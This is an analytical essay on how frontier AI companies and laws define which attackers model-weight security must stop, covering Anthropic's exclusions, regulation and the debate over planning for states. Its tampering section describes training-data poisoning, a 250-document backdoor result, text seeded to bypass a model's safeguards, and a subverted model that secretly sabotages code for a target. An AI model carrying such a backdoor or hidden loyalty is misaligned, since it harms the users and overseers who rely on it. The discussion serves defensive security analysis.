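| OpenAI | April 2025 | Not named | None stated | None |
| xAI | August 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | States, by implication | None |

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic alone published four revisions between April and July 2026, so the 2025 texts are a better guide to each company's approach than to its current defences.

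A company that names no attacker hasn't promised to stop any particular one, so the blank entries for OpenAI and Meta don't mean that they promise more than Anthropic. The blanks also leave outsiders with no standard for judging either company after a break-in. Anthropic's exclusions make it look weaker in a comparison like this, but they also make its position much easier to check.

### Where Anthropic draws the line

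Anthropic calls the stronger of its two sets of protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It applies them to models that could give meaningful help with the threats it worries about most, such as biological weapons. The aim is to be highly protected against "most attackers" who try to steal the weights. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic put three groups outside that aim:

- State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new combinations of software flaws or by compromising an insider.
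- About ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days.
- Sophisticated insiders, and insiders with lasting access to systems that process model weights.

The first exclusion matches the distinction between opportunistic and targeted attacks almost exactly. A state's mass campaign, like the early stage of the SolarWinds attack, would seem to be in scope because it doesn't specifically target Anthropic. It would fall out of scope once the attackers noticed whose network they were in and decided to go further, which is also when it would become most dangerous to the company.

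Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic based the exclusion on skill instead, leaving out state attackers "with capabilities like novel zero-day attack chains". Under that wording, a state that guessed an employee's password would still be in scope. The difference has little practical effect on login security, since a hardware key stops anyone who has only a guessed password, but it matters more for accountability. If a state did get in with a guessed password, Anthropic could cite one passage to argue that it had never promised to stop the attack, and a critic could cite the other to argue that it had.

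Protection against "most attackers" is also a weaker standard than it sounds. If 10,000 groups attack technology companies and Anthropic can stop all but 50 of them, it is protected against 99.5% of attackers. But those 50 would probably include most of the groups with a strong reason to want a frontier model.

The exclusions limit what Anthropic promises, but the company may still try to stop the attackers it excludes. Its plans for ASL-3, listed on a page about the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), included an insider-threat programme and fake model weights as bait. They also included sweeping its offices for hidden surveillance devices, a measure that makes little sense against opportunistic attackers.

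Recruitment suggests the same. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to counter foreign spies, and that OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA. The head of Strider, a firm that tracks state espionage, said big technology companies are now targeted in the same way as countries. These companies evidently take the threat from states seriously, but they aren't ready to be judged on whether they can stop it.

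### Why Anthropic excluded more insiders

In October 2024, Anthropic first specified which attackers ASL-3 covered, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic first deployed models with ASL-3 safeguards that same month, as The Next Web noted. A narrower standard is easier to meet on time, which is a reason to look closely at the company's explanation for the change.

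Anthropic gave three reasons, which it repeats in the list of changes at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. The first concerns biological weapons. At this level, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely than theft to lead to this.

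This is plausible if the thief keeps the model private, but less so if an insider publishes the weights, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. A developer can block a jailbreak once it finds one, but it can't take back published weights, so the damage from theft could last much longer, even if theft is the less likely route.

The second reason is that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the overall risk. Having fewer such employees makes a theft less likely, but a single theft would still do just as much harm.

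The third reason concerns models that can automate AI research. Anthropic argued that the main danger was such a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights. But for models that can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic's later policy recommends that developers guard against theft by the best-resourced attackers, and against malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive. So by 2026 this reason no longer fitted Anthropic's view of the most advanced models, though it could still apply to less capable ones.

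### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" by their access, not their skill, as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. The definition doesn't mention who employs them. Anthropic's models run on cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the definition might cover a technician at one of these companies, whom most people would call an outsider.

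Critics object that this makes the exclusion far larger than it appears. Anthropic includes corporate espionage among the threats it defends against. Google competes with Anthropic directly, and the other cloud providers also develop AI models. If their staff count as insiders, the policy excludes some of the people best placed to carry out corporate espionage. The critics think hundreds of people may have both the opportunity and a motive.

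Anthropic's side has replied that ASL-3 protections cover every environment where its models run, including partners' clouds, and that the company has made no exceptions for them. "Access" can also be read more narrowly. A technician may have permission to maintain a server but not to copy the weights to another machine or to use them without leaving a record. On that reading, doing either would be the kind of breach that the protections should prevent.

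The reply answers the accusation that Anthropic leaves its partners' clouds unprotected. It doesn't show whether the protections would stop the cloud provider's own staff, who may control the building and the machines. Today's AI chips don't fully protect the weights from such people, so a provider's technician could attempt attacks that an ordinary criminal couldn't.

The number of people the exclusion covers matters, whether 20 or several hundred, even if nearly all of them are honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 people at cloud providers could reach the weights, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a thief. The chance that at least one would help is about 26%, though a real theft would also have to get past monitoring. Anthropic could largely settle the dispute by stating whether staff at its cloud providers are in scope, and this would tell an attacker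 very little.

### What changed in August 2026

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the appendix on weight security. The scope of ASL-3 had hardly changed. It still covered criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies but excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks, and the ten controls were the same.

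Anthropic's explanation for excluding these attackers had changed, however. In February, it wrote that stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made. In August, it added that no frontier developer could stop them. This is probably true, but Anthropic can't see inside its competitors' systems any better than other outsiders can, so its claim is weak evidence about any particular competitor.

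Anthropic also gave three reasons to expect the problem to get worse:

- It is adding computing power from many providers, and some have less mature security than others.
- Models are improving faster than defences, so motivated attackers are becoming more sophisticated.
- Developers are closing the easier ways to get a model's abilities, for example by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder, which leaves theft as a relatively better option.

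If the third reason is right, Anthropic needs to protect its weights better as it makes distillation harder, but the scope of that protection did not grow between February and August.

Outsiders also learned less about the controls, because Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six. The secrecy is reasonable, since an attacker could learn something from a list of weaknesses, but it makes the public list of ten controls a poor guide to how many work fully.

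The August report also disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the document, notes that Anthropic considers Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. A state that wanted Model 2 could not distill it, and Anthropic's promises cover neither targeted theft by a state nor a recruit with access to the weights.

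### When would Anthropic plan for states?

Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, Anthropic thinks the industry should take precautions, such as central control of outside software and updates, against "opportunistic theft". For models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research, it thinks developers will probably need security roughly equal to SL4, the level RAND matched to routine operations by leading state groups.

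The company's own plan is less demanding. The company promises at least its existing ASL-3 protections for both kinds of biological risk. For automated research, it promises to run projects exploring "unprecedented levels of security" and to monitor its own AI development closely. It does not promise to reach SL4 by any date.

This was a deliberate retreat from Anthropic's original policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

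The argument has some force for theft. If three developers have equally good models and only one reaches SL4, a state can steal from one of the other two. That developer's extra security protects its own secrets but does little to stop the state from getting an equally good model. The argument gets weaker as one developer's model becomes better than the others, because the state then can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

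Anthropic's policy partly allows for this. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it commits to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risks are contained. That argument would follow Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, so it would probably require security near SL4. If all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic similarly commits to match or exceed them.

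Under the recommendations, developers and states that accept a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Which attackers a developer plans for would therefore depend on international agreements as well as on who is capable of an attack.

These commitments depend on Anthropic deciding that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, which it revised in April and July 2026. Under the current version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research roughly doubles the speed of progress and looks likely to accelerate it further. thezvi expects Anthropic to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. If so, the commitment to plan for states depends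 more on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders than on the written rule.

### The December 2026 assessments

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it independently. Of the later accounts, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) also puts both companies at SL3 or slightly below, while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both below it. All of these accounts retell the Financial Times report, so they don't confirm one another.

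Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. She said this was well below what they would need against a state like China.

Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact grade, but it does little to weaken the conclusion about states, because Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about itself in February and August.

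SL3 should stop insiders as well as gangs, but Anthropic leaves insiders with access to the weights out of scope. It therefore isn't claiming to meet all of SL3, and its own documents would also suggest a grade of roughly "at or just below" SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on AI companies' security, similarly puts frontier developers at about SL3.

The rating for OpenAI is harder to judge because its 2025 framework doesn't state which attackers are out of scope, so there is no public admission to compare the rating with. Because much less is public about OpenAI, an outside review with access to internal systems would be more informative there than at Anthropic.

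Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, drew a different lesson from the reviews. She thought AI companies' spending on cybersecurity didn't match the risks they described in their technology. She thought they could do much more and that governments should require it.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules come closest to such a requirement. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

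The Code comes closest to specifying which attackers companies should plan for. Each company that signs must set a "security goal" stating whom its defences should stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code also lists protections for unreleased weights, such as encryption, background checks and independent security reviews, though a company can use alternatives that achieve the same ends. Companies don't have to apply these protections to a model if anyone can already download a more capable one.

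An earlier draft, from March 2025, proposed that companies should meet at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final version dropped that level and let each company write its own goal. If the final version had kept it, the December assessments would have raised an immediate legal question for two of the largest signatories.

The final wording still creates some difficulty for developers. A company that hires former intelligence officers to deal with foreign spies presumably expects state attacks, so its security goal would seem to have to include states. The goal must include insiders in any case, and the Code makes no exception for those with the most access. Anthropic may have an answer to both points. It handles legal requirements in documents separate from its scaling policy, so the exclusions in that policy don't prove that it is breaking the Code.

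California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law doesn't distinguish an angry employee from an intelligence service, or set a level of protection against either.

Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, and can face fines of up to $1 million per violation if they don't. This makes their promises more meaningful, but also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to withstanding attacks by states takes on a legal risk that one with a vaguer framework avoids.

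SB 53 does little to make quiet thefts public either. It requires developers to report theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident if the theft results in death or injury. Developers would probably not have to report a theft by a government that used the model only for research, even if they discovered it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53. It required protections against unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", and it made the theft of weights a reportable incident when the theft increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature to bring it much closer to SB 53. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California,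 but does not specify which attackers they must be able to stop.

These rules resemble company policies because, as GovAI notes, developers' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Legislators required developers to have such a framework but largely let them decide what goes in it. A regulator can therefore check whether a developer has followed its framework more easily than whether the framework is strong enough.

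### The threat model in practice

The clearest commitments all cover attacks by skilled outsiders without a state's resources, such as ransomware gangs or corporate spies. These attackers require stronger defenses than opportunistic ones do. Controls such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights would be excessive if Anthropic expected only people scanning the internet for easy victims. On RAND's scale, the company is planning for most of OC3, but not for the insiders with the best access.

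The other developers are harder to place. xAI's wording suggests that it plans for a similar attacker. Google's recommendations started at the level for opportunists and rose to the level for states as models became more capable. OpenAI's and Meta's 2025 frameworks don't commit them to planning for strong attackers, though they may well do so in private.

The law sets a lower minimum. A developer could comply with SB 53 by honestly describing defences that would stop no one more capable than a moderately skilled criminal. The EU's Code is stricter because the developer's security goal must cover insider threats and regulators can question whether its defences are adequate, but the developer still writes the first draft of its own threat model.

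The largest gap concerns insiders recruited by a state, where two of Anthropic's exclusions overlap. A state that wants weights from a well-defended network has good reason to recruit someone who already has access. The first exclusion gives "insider compromise" as an example of what a state might do, and the third excludes the insiders a state would most want to recruit.

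## Which threat model should come first?

Frontier developers make their firmest promises about criminals and mostly leave out states. People who study AI security disagree about whether that order is right. Some would fix common weaknesses first because every attacker uses them. Others would start with states because a single theft by a state could do more harm than all other attacks combined. A third group would work on both at once and begin the slowest measures now. Sceptics doubt that a company can keep out a determined state at all and would rather limit the harm after a theft.

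### Common weaknesses first

RAND leans this way when it advises companies to make one security level work well before paying for the next. Anthropic acted on a similar view in May 2026, when it moved staff from its secure research environment to broader security improvements. This approach is appealing partly because the work is achievable. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* describes protecting an AI project from ordinary cybercriminals as difficult but not extraordinarily so, and from a state as extremely difficult.

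Basic defences also stop some attacks by states. As an example with invented figures, suppose a state has two independent routes to a developer's weights. A common route, such as an unpatched server, works with probability 0.3, and an advanced route, such as a chain of zero-days, works with probability 0.2. Both routes fail with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the state succeeds 44% of the time.

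| Common route | Advanced route | Chance that the state succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 44% |
| Closed | Open | 20% |
| Open | Closed | 30% |
| Closed | Closed | 0% |

If the developer can afford to close only one route and both cost the same, it should close the common one, because that lowers the state's chance of success by 24 percentage points, compared with 14 for the advanced route. So even a developer that worries only about states may do best to start with patching and passwords.

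But further patching cannot reduce the remaining 20%. The two kinds of defence also reinforce each other. Closing the advanced route lowers the state's chance of success by 14 points while the common route is open, and by 20 points once the common route is closed. A developer that stops after the basics therefore stops when advanced defences would help most.

The example optimistically assumes that the state doesn't react. If losing the common route made the state put more effort into zero-days and raised their chance of success from 20% to 30%, the developer's risk would fall to 30% instead of 20%. That would still be an improvement, but a much smaller one.

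The bigger problem with this position is that basic security work is never finished. Organisations fully fix only a minority of the exploited flaws that scanners find on their systems, and a large company can always find another forgotten server. A developer that puts off preparing for state attackers until this work is done may never start.

### States first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for planning for state attackers first in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model able to automate AI research, just as its developer was about to use it. China could use the copy immediately, and an American lead would vanish even if China had been far behind. Both countries would then race ahead with no time for caution. The essay treats a lead of one or two years as a reasonable margin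 for making advanced AI safe, but a lead of one or two months as no margin.

The argument for acting early depends on how long the defences take to build. Protecting weights from a state would need new hardware and differently designed clusters, which Aschenbrenner thought would probably take years. A developer that waited for clear evidence of the danger would have to choose between pausing and letting the model be stolen.

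Aschenbrenner did not think the model weights of the time mattered much, and wrote that a stolen GPT-4 would do little for China without the recipe behind it. He saw the urgent risk as the loss of research ideas, which could be worth as much as a tenfold to hundredfold increase in computing power. He predicted that American developers would leak crucial ideas to China within 12 to 24 months.

That period ended in mid-2026, and it is hard to say whether the prediction came true. The essay predicted that private models would pull far ahead of open ones unless the ideas leaked. The best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, are only months behind. Leaked ideas could explain this, but so could distillation or good research in China.

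Even in this essay, Aschenbrenner saw plenty of easy improvements that would help against ordinary economic espionage. He pointed to quantitative trading firms as proof that private companies can keep secrets. People told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out such a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep it. He also wrote that developers need only stay ahead of China's actual spying effort, which was not yet at full strength. In the short term, then, a developer would have much the same list of tasks whether it put states or common weaknesses first. The disagreement is over whether to start the slow, expensive work at the same time.

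### How large would the loss have to be?

The disagreement is about how much a successful state theft would cost, as some more invented numbers show. Suppose a developer faces 50 opportunistic attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and each success costs $5 million. It should expect one success a year, for an expected annual loss of $5 million. Suppose it also faces one state campaign a year with a 20% chance of success. The state campaign has the higher expected cost if a successful theft would cost more than $25 million, because 20% of $25 million is $5 million.

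A theft might not reach that threshold, even though training a frontier model costs several times as much, because the developer still has its own copy. It may lose sales, part of its lead and some of its reputation. If a state uses the stolen model only inside an intelligence service, the developer might lose less than $25 million and never find out.

Other people could lose far more than the developer. If the stolen model contributed to $10 billion of harm, the expected loss from the state campaign would be $2 billion a year, 400 times the loss from opportunists. The developer would then have a financial reason to put opportunists first, while the public would have a reason to put states first, even if they agreed on every probability. The dispute is mostly about how large the loss would be and who would bear it, so better statistics on how often each kind of attack happens would not settle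 it.

The $25 million threshold also depends on every opportunistic success causing only a modest loss. If one in a hundred successes cost $2.5 billion, roughly the damage from the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, the expected loss from opportunists would rise to about $30 million a year. A state theft would then have to cost more than $150 million for the expected loss from states to be higher.

Total losses also don't show where a developer should spend its next million dollars. For example, $1 million of basic improvements might halve the opportunists' chance of success, which would save $2.5 million a year. The same money spent on advanced defences might cut the state's chance only from 20% to 19%, which would save more than $2.5 million a year only if a theft cost over $250 million. That threshold would be higher if the basic improvements also made theft harder for the state. Developers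 know much less about how well advanced defences work, because there are so few public cases of states attacking developers.

### Both at once, divided by lead time

The SL5 Task Force sets priorities by how long each defence takes to put in place, rather than by ranking attackers. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* covers only measures that a developer must plan years ahead, and leaves many established controls to later versions. By this reasoning, a developer should start talking to chip makers now, while it is still patching its servers.

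Nevo calls the aim "optionality", meaning that developers and governments prepare the tools but decide later whether to use them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds a reason to hurry: companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate. Any they finish without strong protection may need rebuilding later.

Suppose that building strong protection into a new data centre adds $500 million to its cost, while adding it later would cost $2 billion. Building it in is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above 25%. These figures are again invented, but a developer can use the same reasoning without being sure that a state will attack.

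Some of this parallel work is already happening. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop on data-centre security, published by the US standards agency NIST (2026), put a proposed RAND standard for SL3 in the same session as the task force's requirements for SL5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation presented its own framework there.

The position has a practical weakness because both kinds of work may need the same people. In May, Anthropic took staff away from long-term work to speed up general improvements. Parallel work is easier when the slow measures need chip designers and construction firms than when they need the company's own security engineers. A developer can use lead times to decide when to start each task, but not how much to spend on it.

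Waiting to use the defences is also risky. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months as the target for switching to SL5 once a developer has decided to. But a state might have got in long before that decision. Some known intrusions have lasted more than a year, and a recruited employee could stay for longer. Unless the developer found them first, the attacker would already be inside when the new defences went up. The defences also couldn't recover any research ideas that had already leaked.

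The option may also arrive too late. IST expects that, without a change of course, developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research, which is when they would most want it.

### Can any company keep out a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Schneier held a similar view of skilled attackers who want one particular victim. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who estimated that, even after an all-out private effort to protect a highly advanced model's weights, China could probably still steal them if that were its first priority. The expert thought that only something close to a government project would bring the chance of theft below 10%. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that no frontier developer could stop the most capable attackers.

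If they are right, it may seem better to spend the money on limiting the harm after a theft. RAND called planning for this important but left it out of its 2024 study. One approach is to restrict the supply of AI chips, which would make stolen weights harder to use. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends running its downloadable Kimi K3 model on at least 64 AI processors. A stolen frontier model would probably need similar hardware, and far more of it to serve many users at once.

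Deterrence is another approach. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority, but not among the ten most cost-effective. A state caught attacking American companies risks retaliation and diplomatic damage, according to *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI models (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026).

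These measures work worst against the attackers who are hardest to keep out. Needing 64 processors might stop a terrorist group, but not a major power. A watermark or secret phrase helps only if the thief publishes the weights or lets outsiders use the model. Deterrence works only if a government knows about the theft and can show who did it, and a spy agency would try to prevent both.

The sceptics also conclude more than their evidence supports. They may be right that a state can steal almost anything it makes one of its few highest priorities, but it can't give every target that priority. Banerjee and Aarne note that states have limited numbers of zero-days and may not want to waste them on lesser targets. A defence that forces a state to use its best people and tools on a theft makes it give up something else it wanted.

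Partial protection also limits how many groups end up with a model. Two governments that have each stolen it will probably guard it from their rivals. If twenty groups could steal it, it's much more likely that at least one would sell or publish it.

Delaying theft also helps the developer a lot, even if the sceptics are right that the state will succeed eventually. If a state has a 50% chance of stealing a model each year, the model has a 25% chance of going two years without being stolen. Lowering the yearly chance of theft to 20% raises the two-year figure to 64%.

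### Who should pay for protection against states?

A developer has a financial incentive to spend too little on security, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, as in the $10 billion example, and because strong security slows research.

Aschenbrenner calls the slowdown from security measures a "tragedy of the commons". If only one company became 10% slower, it would fall behind its competitors. But if every American company accepted the same delay, he argues, the country would keep a lead that grew at 90% of full speed, which is better than losing the whole lead to theft.

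This comparison assumes that theft is certain without the measures and impossible with them. The case is weaker but still plausible under milder assumptions. Suppose a theft would destroy the whole benefit of the research. If the measures removed the risk completely, a 10% slowdown would be worth accepting once the original risk was above 10%. If they only halved the risk, the original risk would have to be above about 18%.

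Developers may also struggle to persuade others that the time for such measures has come. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it said it had expected clear evidence of dangerous abilities to help it win support for action across the industry. But the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models were available.

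Governments could change these incentives by sharing intelligence, sharing costs or imposing duties. Sharing intelligence looks like the easiest place to start. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked exchanging information about threats and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and it was one of only two priorities on both lists. Nevo suggests giving key employees security clearances faster, so that agencies can show them classified warnings. Banerjee and Aarne want a permanent centre where frontier developers and national security agencies exchange what they know. A developer is unlikely to learn by itself that a foreign service is trying to recruit from a certain team, so a warning would be very useful.

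Public money could pay for defences that mainly protect the public. Governments could also contribute skills. Nevo proposes test attacks in which the National Security Agency, the CIA and US Cyber Command would use zero-days, physical break-ins and real employees' credentials. Commercial testers can't fully imitate such an operation. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to developers that reach a high security level. That could be a strong incentive for companies short of power, but verifying the level would be hard without access to their systems.

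The third option is to require strong security by law. Companies covered by the law would no longer put themselves at a disadvantage to each other by being careful, but foreign competitors could carry on as before. Nobody can meet SL5 today, so if the law required it now, developers would have to stop building frontier models or break the law. A duty to prepare, with deadlines for data-centre designs and staff vetting, would be more realistic.

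Many of these proposals come from a small group of people. Nevo led RAND's study of weight security, wrote the plan for a national programme and is a senior author of the priorities paper by Gekker and colleagues. Agreement among these three documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on its proponents' authority, because it follows from who would suffer the harm.

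### Is theft the right thing to worry about?

Stealing a model leaves the original unchanged, whereas tampering with it harms everyone who relies on it, and they may go on trusting it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. For example, a subverted coding model might write good software for most customers but add subtle flaws when it detects that it is working for the US government. A more advanced model might have a "secret loyalty" and look for ways to help the attacker without waiting for a signal.

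An attacker may not need to enter the developer's network to do this. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model and gave users a way around its safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The result may not hold exactly for frontier models, which are much larger, but the number of documents needed did not grow with model size.

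This method is unpredictable because an outsider can't know whether the text will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. Tampering with the private data that developers use in the last stages of training should be more reliable, but it usually requires an insider.

Tampering is mostly a reason to plan for states. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist groups, and think criminals are unlikely to tamper with models because there is little money in doing so. Yet Pliny's example shows that one person can carry out the simplest form of tampering, planting text on the public internet, which takes few resources. A developer could therefore be well protected against gangs trying to steal weights and still be exposed to an amateur trying to corrupt them.

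Some defences against theft do little against tampering. A limit on outgoing data, for example, doesn't stop an attacker from getting 250 poisoned documents into the training data. A developer would have to check where its training data came from, test the finished model for hidden behaviour and monitor it in use. It could also digitally sign each saved copy of the weights so that staff would notice if somebody swapped in another version. Restricting access and requiring a second approval help against both theft and tampering, which is a reason to fund them before controls that only slow a thief down.

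It is less clear how urgent the danger is. Simple backdoors are already possible, but Banerjee and Aarne think today's models aren't capable enough to carry out a secret loyalty. They also accept that states are unlikely to sabotage today's models, but expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons and infrastructure. Their main real-world case involved a researcher, not a state. Tampering is a good reason to widen the threat model, but there is little evidence yet that it is a bigger risk than theft.

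### How long are stolen weights worth protecting?

Downloadable models raise a different doubt about the value of securing weights. As RAND observed, there is no point in guarding individual copies of a model that anyone can download. If a model of similar ability will be freely available in six months, stolen weights give the thief an advantage for only about six months. Open models have recently lagged by roughly that long on cyber tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that hostile groups would not necessarily have trouble getting open models, so many could wait for one.

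To pass the $25 million threshold, the harm from a theft has to average about $1 million a month if it lasts two years, but more than $4 million a month if it lasts six months. A short lag therefore weakens the case for putting states first.

However, the lag is usually measured from a model's release, and a developer may use a model internally for months before that, or never release it. A state that stole such a model early would have longer to use it before an open model caught up. A state with lasting access could also take each new model as it appeared and never fall behind. Security against states therefore protects a series of leads, even if each one is short. And if the stolen model speeds up AI research, some of the benefit lasts after an open model catches up.

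Thiergart adds that even with good open models, developers would still need security against sabotage. If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced, neither would have much to steal, but each would have a strong reason to slow the other down. Thiergart worries most about when AI begins to automate its own development, because progress might then be so fast that a developer delayed by a few weeks could never catch up.

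If weights lose their value quickly, that also helps the defender, who only has to protect them until then. A state with a 20% chance of stealing the weights within a year has about an 11% chance within six months, assuming the risk is constant. A strict limit on outgoing data could delay a thief for about six months, by which time a comparable open model might be available. But a thief who compressed the weights first might finish in under two weeks and have most of the six months left to use them before such a model appeared.
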